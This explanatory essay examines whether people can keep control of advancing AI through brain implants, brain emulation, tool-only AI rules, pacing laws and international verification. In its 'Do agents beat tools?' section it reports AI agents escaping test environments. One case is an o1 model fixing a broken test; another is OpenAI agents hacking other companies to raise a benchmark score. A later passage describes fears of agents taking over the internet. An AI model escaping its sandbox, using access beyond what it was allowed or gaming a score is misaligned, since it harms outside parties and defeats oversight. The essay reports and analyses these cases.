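More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. In November 2026, Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US drug regulator had let the company begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, which causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible.

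| What the user does | Electrodes | Best reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a cursor (Neuralink) | 1,024 | 11.32 bits per second |
| Tries to speak (University of California, Davis) | 256 | 56 words per minute |
| Tries to move fingers on a keyboard (BrainGate) | not given | 22 words per minute |

The cursor speed measures how quickly and accurately a user picks targets. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so picking the right square out of 1,024 once a second would be about 10 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts able-bodied people using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. Laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, so comparisons between devices are rough.

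The speech figure comes from Casey Harrell, who has ALS. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and produced close to two million words. In controlled tests, over 99% of the words were correct. The typing figure, from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, is for the faster of two participants, who got 1.6% of words wrong.

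These devices already give people like Harrell and Arbaugh much more control over their own lives. But the devices restore abilities that most people have. Someone who can speak at 150 words per minute would communicate more slowly with Harrell's implant, and would need surgery to get it.

More electrodes might change that, but electrodes often fail. In 2024, Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported Musk's estimate that about 400 of the second recipient's 1,024 electrodes were giving signals. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits per second for a rival implant. That rate measures how much information the device can transfer, not how much a person can express through it.

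### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Few healthy people will accept brain surgery for a small convenience such as less typing. Altman co-founded Merge Labs to build an interface that reaches far more neurons with much less invasive hardware. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI and others. Another founder, Alex Blania, said a device that helps people use AI to imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself". The company will begin with patients, but one of its scientists, Sumner Norman, believes that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum".

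Its first line of research combines ultrasound with proteins. Ultrasound passes through centimetres of tissue, whereas today's electrodes reach a few millimetres. Ultrasound can also distinguish points about a tenth of a millimetre apart. Aleph, another company in the field, calculates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph has used ultrasound to make a detailed picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain through the intact skull.

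Current ultrasound methods mostly track the extra blood that active neurons draw, which takes time to arrive. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the delay at one to two seconds. That is too slow for the millisecond connection Buterin wants. The paper adds that nobody yet knows how safe years of exposure would be. Merge Labs hopes to get a better signal from proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity detectable by ultrasound.

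Getting the proteins into the brain would probably require gene therapy. Core Memory notes that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose large enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years. Merge Labs is well funded, but its work is still research, so people can't count on it to help them keep up with AI systems that improve every few months.

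### Ten bits per second

A better interface might also be limited by how fast the person using it can handle information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of this speed. They found rates of around 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, moving, perceiving and memorising.

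They counted only information that changes the result of the task. Pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. For typing, the calculation is

*information rate* = *characters per second* × *bits per character*

A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. By the same method, Harrell's 56 words a minute is about 5 bits per second.

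At 10 bits per second, a person would need a little over nine days without sleep to produce one megabyte, which is 8 million bits. Harrell's two million words contain only about 1.2 megabytes of information, though they include nearly everything he told his family and colleagues through the device in almost two years.

Musk's argument depends on people thinking of what to say faster than they can type it. If people also choose what to say at about 10 bits per second, a faster way to output it won't help much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone using an implant with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as someone making a phone call.

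Their figures don't prove this, because they all come from people using ordinary bodies, and thought might run faster than hands and mouths can express it. Jiang leaves open how much faster, but gives a reason to doubt that the gap is enormous. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold, but the rhythms of their electrical activity hardly changed. One explanation is that brains have to match the timing of muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same in all mammals. A brain that evolved to run a body may have had no use for plans that came thousands of times faster than the body could act.

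The rest of the brain's work goes into carrying out decisions, as solving a Rubik's cube shows. The solver decides which face to turn a few times a second. Her fingers, reflexes and sense of touch carry out each turn, in movements far too complicated to describe at 10 bits per second. AI could similarly carry out a brief instruction in great detail, but it can already do that with a typed one.

Suppose the manager whose agents work fifty times as fast as she does gets an implant. Approving a plan used to take her four hours, two of reading and writing and two of thinking. If the implant makes her reading and writing ten times as fast, she needs 2.2 hours, and if it makes them instantaneous, she still needs two. That is useful, but she is still far from keeping up, because even in the instantaneous case each agent does 100 hours of work at her speed while it waits for her, down from 200.

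### Would the human part still decide?

Ten bits per second can be enough for people to stay in control. A parliament's vote on whether to ratify a treaty conveys only one bit, but it may decide more than a typist's work does in a year. To choose well, people need to understand the options and have time to think about them.

An interface gets much of its speed by guessing what the user wants, and the guesses can be wrong. Neuralink has demonstrated a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target the user seems to want. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. A wrong guess about which policy someone supports would matter far more than a wrong click, which wastes only a second.

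Jiang explains why a brain signal is not yet a decision. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, have just read it or are trying not to say it. They may also prepare a movement and then cancel it. A signal counts as their own expression only if they recognise and confirm it. Halfway through a debate, a legislator's implant might detect that she was leaning towards a bill. If it cast her vote then, it would record a passing inclination. If it waited for her to make up her mind, voting would take about as long as a show of hands.

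The more a merged system gains by not waiting for its human part, the less the human part decides. People have the same problem with AI advisers, but an adviser connected to the brain is harder to ignore. A brain-computer interface could also detect fear, preferences or fatigue that the user hadn't chosen to reveal, giving anyone with access to those signals an advantage in dealing with her.

Writing to the brain adds a worse risk, because a system that could alter its user's wishes directly might seem perfectly obedient by fulfilling wishes it had created. An insecure implant would also make it much easier for a rival to manipulate the user of an adviser, as Christiano feared. People who wanted to keep control would have good reason to accept interfaces that read from the brain long before ones that write to it.

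### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation would run a mind on computers, avoiding the limits of biological brains, and more powerful hardware could make it think faster. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording, mapping and modelling.

- While the animal or person is alive, researchers record as many neurons as they can, to learn how the cells behave.
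- After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
- Modellers turn the map into equations for each neuron and connection, adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and give the model a real or simulated body.

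An emulation in this strict sense has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. An AI trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would either recall the memory or find that it had none. So even a convincing chatbot imitation of a dead relative is not a step towards emulation.

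Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of progress shows how quickly the difficulty grows with the size of the brain. The neuron counts below are approximate.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several individuals | About half | Crawl and respond to simple cues |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
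| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Reproduce pieces of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Tiny areas, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a model that reproduces everything it does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, can simulate basic movement but not learning. A newer model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag path. One reason for the slow progress is that wiring alone doesn't determine behaviour. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

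Efforts to model the fly's brain have gone better than the worm's history would suggest. The fly's connectome was enough for modellers to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But predicting a circuit falls far short of reproducing an individual fly and what it has learned, and an emulation of a person would need to include that person's memories.

Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Teams are now attempting volumes ten times as large, which would still be 2–3% of a mouse brain. The human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

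### What a human emulation would cost

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's. To reduce the total to $10 billion, researchers would have to get the cost below 12 cents per neuron. AI that traces neurons with fewer errors is already helping to lower the cost, and it may help much more.

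The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much as a mouse's. The best compression methods might shrink that by a factor of 128, to about 20 exabytes, which would still fill about 20 million one-terabyte drives.

Running the model looks easier than building it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human brain. That is the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips they use for comparison, and AI companies own many times that number. But nobody would know what model to load onto them. Recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably stay out of reach for a long time, so modellers would have to work out how each cell behaves from its shape and chemistry, which they can't yet do reliably even for a worm.

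Predictions of when uploading will be possible vary widely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate. Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), assumed it would happen within about a century. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so more money and staff could speed it up considerably. Even so, superintelligence would probably arrive well before emulation unless governments held AI back. Superintelligent AI might then finish developing emulation quickly, but people would be trusting it to copy their minds without altering them, so they would need to have solved alignment first.

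### Would the copy be you?

Suppose a dying woman called Anna lets a company preserve and scan her brain. An emulation of it wakes up in a simulated room, remembers signing the consent form and asks for her daughter. Some philosophers think people consist of their memories, character and plans, so they would say Anna has survived. Others think people are living bodies, or at least living brains. They would say Anna died and the emulation is a new person with her memories.

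The first view is harder to hold because the company could run the same scan twice. The two Annas would immediately begin to have different thoughts, so they can't both be the one woman who signed the form, and neither has a better claim to be her. It would be odd if Anna's survival depended on whether a technician ran the scan a second time. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about whether things like our memories and intentions carry on, rather than about strict identity. On his view, if Anna's carry on in two people, she has kept what mattered to her, even if we can't say which of them is Anna.

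Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain a little at a time, switching each part over to a computer while the patient stays awake and notices nothing. This seems less alarming than scanning the whole brain at once, because there is no moment when the patient obviously dies. But both procedures leave a program and a discarded brain, so it is hard to see why going slowly should matter so much.

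Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies machine minds, thinks people should take this uncertainty much more seriously than technologists do. In *Artificial You* (2019), she warns that someone who merges with AI might unknowingly end their own life. Chips might not support consciousness, in which case each replacement would diminish it. Even if they did, enough changes to a mind might leave a different person in the body. She proposes a test in which doctors temporarily replace part of a brain with a chip and ask the patient whether anything is missing. But if the chip copied the neurons' outputs perfectly, the patient would give the same answer whether or not anything was missing.

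Her warning applies most to emulation and least to implants like Arbaugh's, which leave the brain to do its own thinking. The warning gives individuals a strong reason to wait, especially if they are healthy, since a person close to death has much less to lose.

Humanity's control of its future depends less on whether Anna herself survives than on whether her emulation still has human values and can act on them. If Parfit is right, or even if Anna died but her emulation cares about what she cared about, someone recognisably human could still be making the decisions. But Anna might survive in full and control nothing, because she would be running on somebody else's computers. Their owner could pause her, edit her or restart her from a copy saved before she refused a request. An emulated person would need secure hardware and enforceable rights to control even herself.

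### What copying and competition would do

*The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to work out what would happen if emulations were cheap. Hanson calls them "ems" and applies ordinary economics to people whom employers can copy. He assumes that firms and ems compete fairly freely, and that nobody yet understands the copied minds well enough to redesign them.

Wages fall first. In an invented example, an emulated engineer costs $2 an hour to run, and each copy can do work worth $50 an hour. If she insists on $50, the employer looks for another engineer who will let the firm copy him for $40, and then another who will take $30. Copies of a single person willing to work for $2.10 can fill every vacancy. The invoice clerk's highest wage depended on the rent of a computer, but ems also have to pay that rent to stay alive, so they can't hold out for long.

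Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand original people, those best at their jobs and most willing to do them. Many copies would exist for a few hours to finish a task, then end or retire to a much slower speed. He thinks most ems would find their lives worth living, partly because employers would choose to copy people who liked working. Critics can reply that contentment selected in this way is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for the ems.

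People who had never been copied could no longer compete for jobs. Those with shares or land could live well on them, since Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, but those without would depend on charity or the state. He guesses that a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a biological human, so a four-year term of office would feel to ems like four thousand years. Biological voters would have the manager's problem with her agents, but twenty times worse, even though the ems had all started out as human minds.

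An emulated person can therefore be both a human and a digital successor. Emulation would look like an extreme form of augmentation if most people could become ems on similar terms and could refuse to be copied or edited. But if copies of a thousand people ran the world and the other eight billion people had no part in running it, those copies would have succeeded most of humanity, in Torres's sense.

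Competition would also keep changing the ems. Firms that copied the most obedient and tireless version of each worker would outgrow firms that didn't, and after many rounds the typical em might have little in common with the person who was scanned except her memories. Hanson's forecast depends on weak regulation, and governments could limit copying or require each copy's consent. But they would have to pass those limits early, because ems running at a thousand times human speed would have almost three years to prepare for each day of legislative debate.

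## Could AI be built only as a tool?

People who hope to keep up with AI by changing themselves also need AI development to slow down, because enhanced children take two decades to grow up and nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain. Governments could slow it by letting companies build AI tools but not AI that can replace people. Anthony Aguirre set out a detailed plan for this in *Keep the Future Human*. Some months later, he argued in *Control Inversion* that nobody could control a superintelligence.

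### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one AI system. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take consequential actions without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do many things its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

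People have been so hard to replace because they combine expertise, breadth and the ability to act on their own. If a system lacks one of these, people have a chance to catch its mistakes. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms experts but has no other skills. In 2023, the chatbot GPT-4 could discuss almost anything, but it was no expert and did nothing until somebody typed a question. A system with all three abilities would have none of these limits.

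Aguirre would allow systems with two of the properties, under supervision. A medical adviser might know more than any doctor and answer questions on any subject, as long as people carried out the treatment. He compares such tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but manageable, and AGI to a pet tiger.

Aguirre admits that the properties are hard to keep apart. A programmer can turn a very capable adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer. He suggests training models that plan badly or avoid questions about actions, but a customer could reasonably see both as defects. He also wants developers to state the probability that a system escapes its limits and justify the figure, as aircraft makers do for engine failure. Mathematicians can prove that short programs stay within set limits, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model.

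### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model at 10²⁷, more than any model had used when he wrote in March 2025, and would cap the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations per second. He estimates that an ordinary chatbot needs only about 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second to keep up with a person's reading and writing. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, needed roughly 10²⁰ to solve hard puzzles as fast as people do. The speed cap would hold the most demanding reasoning of that period to about human speed, while simpler work could still run thousands of times faster.

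The total includes everything that contributed to a system's output. If a company trained a small model on the answers of a large one, the operations used to train the large model would count too. Otherwise companies could evade the cap by splitting the work.

Enforcement would rely on the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Chipmakers could give each chip a secret key for signing messages and design it to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. They could also design chips to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Regulators could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

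Liability could come sooner, because courts already handle it. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems caused, however careful they had been. The law treats people who keep wild animals similarly. Victims could claim the full amount from any company involved, and executives who were grossly negligent could be personally liable. A developer could return to the ordinary liability rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, so tools would be cheaper to sell than agents.

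Liability is least effective at deterring the worst harms, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to make it pay. Aguirre therefore also wants licences, with requirements that get stricter as the risk rises. The main requirement is a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of major harm is below an agreed level.

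| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guarantees, and an off switch nobody can remove |
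| Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned until countries agree to raise the cap |

Under this plan, people would give up the fastest route to new medicines and wealth. Aguirre thinks they would lose surprisingly little, because narrow systems can do a lot with few resources. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. The United States would first ask companies to pause training runs above the cap, then license large clusters. But the plan works only if at least the United States and China each decide, for their own reasons, that they don't want superintelligence.

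### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described another way to do without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops. A city that wanted a bridge might use one service to draft designs, another to estimate costs and a third to check for weaknesses. None of these services would need goals for the city's future.

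Drexler thought services could also automate AI research. One service might propose a new model, another train it and a third test it, while people chose which services to develop. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system improving itself, and together the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could.

But someone has to decide which service to call next, and what to do when two of them disagree. A busy city engineer would gladly pay for a service that made these decisions for her, and that service would be an agent. Drexler didn't deny that people would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The essay adds that anyone with good enough tools could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. Drexler's model explains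 how people could get the benefits of superintelligence without an agent, but not how they could stop someone else from building one.

### Do agents beat tools?

The standard objection is that tools would lose to agents in any free market. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools would be less intelligent as well as less efficient and less valuable. On the economic side, a program that recommends share trades to a person will lose money to one that makes the trades itself, because prices move while the person is reading.

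Agents also have an advantage in learning, because an agent can look for the data it most needs, while a passive model learns from whatever data its developers give it. A chemistry model trained on published papers might give an uncertain prediction for a reaction that nobody has written about, but an agent could run the experiment. Deciding how long to think about a problem, or which calculation to try next, is also a kind of action, so a system that learns to choose its actions well can get better results from the same computer.

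*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for a plan may recommend putting itself in charge. If a company asks for the best plan that uses its own resources, those resources include the tool, which may be smarter than anyone on the staff. The directors could refuse, but they would be turning down the plan that scored highest on the goal they had set.

The market in 2026 supports the economic half of the argument. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reached annualised sales of $1 billion within six months of its general release in 2025. Companies now run thousands of agents, and OpenAI's own agents do several days' work per researcher every day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Nobody could sell that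 much software as a tool for office workers, so the figure makes sense only if AI does much of the work that companies now pay people to do.

Gwern's claim about learning has also held up, though less completely. Training by trial and reward on long tasks produced much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming, and also made models more likely to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. But models still get much of their knowledge by predicting text, which doesn't require acting in the world, so companies could stop building agents without losing that knowledge.

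Sales figures also leave out the harm that agents do to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. If developers had to pay the full cost of such incidents, some agents would be worth less than the tools they replaced. Leaded petrol, which also harmed people who didn't buy it, outsold the alternatives until governments banned it. Gwern gives good reasons to think that companies won't choose tools on their own, but much weaker reasons to think that a law couldn't make them do so.

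### Less than a ban

Several proposals would steer AI without banning general agents. One is Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. Buterin, who also hopes people will merge with machines, wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections and software that engineers can prove secure. This requires almost no sacrifice, and anyone with money can start without permission. But it protects people only if defences improve as fast as AI's ability to get past them.

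Buterin accepted that defence might fall behind. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. With this measure, d/acc would need almost as much agreement as Aguirre's plan, and people would temporarily give up much more computing power than under his plan.

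The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies, has imagined both approaches succeeding by 2035. In its Tool AI scenario, societies keep AI bounded and use it to help scientists, teachers and officials. This means giving up autonomous AGI, and governments have to enforce that choice. In its d/acc scenario, many groups hold moderately powerful systems and no single one dominates. Societies lose the efficiency of a few giant systems, and the companies that own such systems have to share capability or lose their lead. The scenarios are useful descriptions of what people might aim for, but we can't use them to judge how likely companies are to accept either arrangement.

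Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. Microsoft would aim for superhuman ability in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and would keep the systems within limits and under human direction. This resembles Aguirre's rule against combining all three properties, except that Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion, which would have to be general. Microsoft can choose on its own to give up the unlimited, autonomous system that its rivals are trying to build, but it can't make them do the same. Suleyman seems to agree. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "there is no path forward without regulation".

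Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, want to keep people involved in AI research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that companies train AI to collaborate with people on research by suggesting ideas, designing experiments and analysing errors. Humans and AI would become more capable together, instead of AI improving itself without human involvement. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster as well as safer, at least while people have something to add.

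That condition is the weak point, because a person who works with a stronger AI usually makes the result worse. Once AI did better research alone, a laboratory that kept people involved would be slower, and competitors that didn't do the same would overtake it. A formal rule might require all of them to keep people involved. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* describes a proposal by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself or another without explicit human approval and assistance. It also warns that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. A researcher who approves a thousand experiments a day has too little time to examine each one to be a real partner in the research.

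### How much time would a slowdown buy?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

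Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI laboratories to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. Two laboratories might both prefer a slower race. But if only one slows down, the other gains customers and a lead, and if one speeds up, the other has to be less careful to keep up. A good inspection system would let each slow down without having to trust the other.

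In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which explains why he now wants a slowdown after thinking in 2023 that it made little sense. Early models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

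In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block dangerous training or releases. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

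Anthropic has tried some of this voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much each step would delay dangerous AI. He assumed that the waits would begin by January 2027 or continue throughout the period of fastest progress. His figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

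| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. An enhanced child needs about 240 months to reach twenty, and even the longest wait in the table would provide only about five. Amodei wants time for alignment research, and a delay of months could help with that. Lifland thinks even alignment needs many years, longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research now while trying to negotiate a deal.

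VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to adopt shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This fits augmentation better than a fixed delay does, because the limits could rise as people became more capable. But AI already surpasses people at some tasks and fails at others, so someone would have to decide which abilities counted. If the measure of human ability included help from AI, the limits would rise whenever AI improved and so wouldn't restrain it.

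### Whom would the rules protect?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve it rather than the public. His main argument is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on them, while a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 40%.

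A size threshold could exempt start-ups, but it is hard to set. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports on a draft law that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. Sacks objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Aguirre's figures support his objection, since by early 2025 about $5 million worth of the newest chips could perform that many operations in several months. Aguirre would require companies above this threshold only to report what they were doing.

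The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the waiting period, which applies only to companies with significantly better models than before. But if every leading company waits, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the political right that "capture" is the wrong word because big business was behind these rules from the start.

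Amodei may be sincere and still benefit from the rules, so his motives don't tell us whether the rules are good. It makes more sense to ask who would write and enforce them. The rules would answer much of the criticism if they required outside evaluators whom the companies couldn't dismiss and exempted small models that pose little danger. Some small models are dangerous, though, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

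Sacks's alternative is for the companies to stop on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he rejected an exemption from competition law and government approval, and would rely on product liability and market pressure instead. The European Union will begin to apply strict product liability to standalone software on 9 December 2026. Aguirre also favours liability, but thinks that preventing large-scale harm takes regulation as well. The lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI laws want more than liability or their own laws. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only thing that could prevent such harm.

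The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

### Could rivals check each other?

An agreement between the United States and China would have to work even if each expected the other to cheat. The Toda Peace Institute recommends borrowing from arms control, which has long had to work between rivals who distrust each other. It also recommends giving authority to a body that no single coalition controls. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were computing. A waiting period is harder to check than a cap, because inspectors would have to know which model had helped with which piece of research. Embedded evaluators could find out, but neither government is likely to let a rival's evaluators into its best laboratory.

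Chip controls raise the problem of who would operate them, since neither China nor the United States would accept chips that the other could switch off. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from several parties, so that no single government could disable it or secretly exempt itself. Both countries' chip makers would have to build this in, and inspectors would have to find the older chips that lacked it.

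The two governments also disagree about where to start. Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their large lead in computing power, and Amodei wants to maintain limits on chip exports while seeking cooperation. A lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down a little. But China has less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place, and export limits encourage it to make chips that no American company can monitor. Aguirre would offer access to chips as a reward for joining an agreement.

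At first, cheating would be hard to hide. By Aguirre's figures, a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A secret project running its chips at 40% of that rate would need about 80,000 of them to reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations within a year. The chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and inspectors could look for the power lines and the heat.

This advantage would fade as training methods improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate also held for the most capable AI, the project would need about 800 chips after five years and about eight after ten. The international agency would have to keep lowering the cap and eventually police ordinary offices. To keep the cap effective until a child conceived today turned twenty, governments would probably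 also have to restrict research into better training methods. That research requires far less equipment, and researchers can email their results across a border.

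## Would property, votes and laws keep people in charge?

If governments don't manage to keep AI a tool, companies will probably build agents that do most of the world's work. If these agents are broadly obedient, people could command them through existing property rights, elections, and laws enforced by courts. But these institutions developed among people who needed each other's work, and they might not serve most people as well without that need.

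### Would owners stay in charge?

Ownership would matter much more than it does now. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel discuss the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. But robots don't need workers to operate them, so extra robots would remain useful, and capital's share could approach 100%.

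Most people own little of the capital that would benefit from automation. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which isn't used to produce chips or robots. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For American incomes it is 0.42, and the highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest it could settle around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved and invested equally well.

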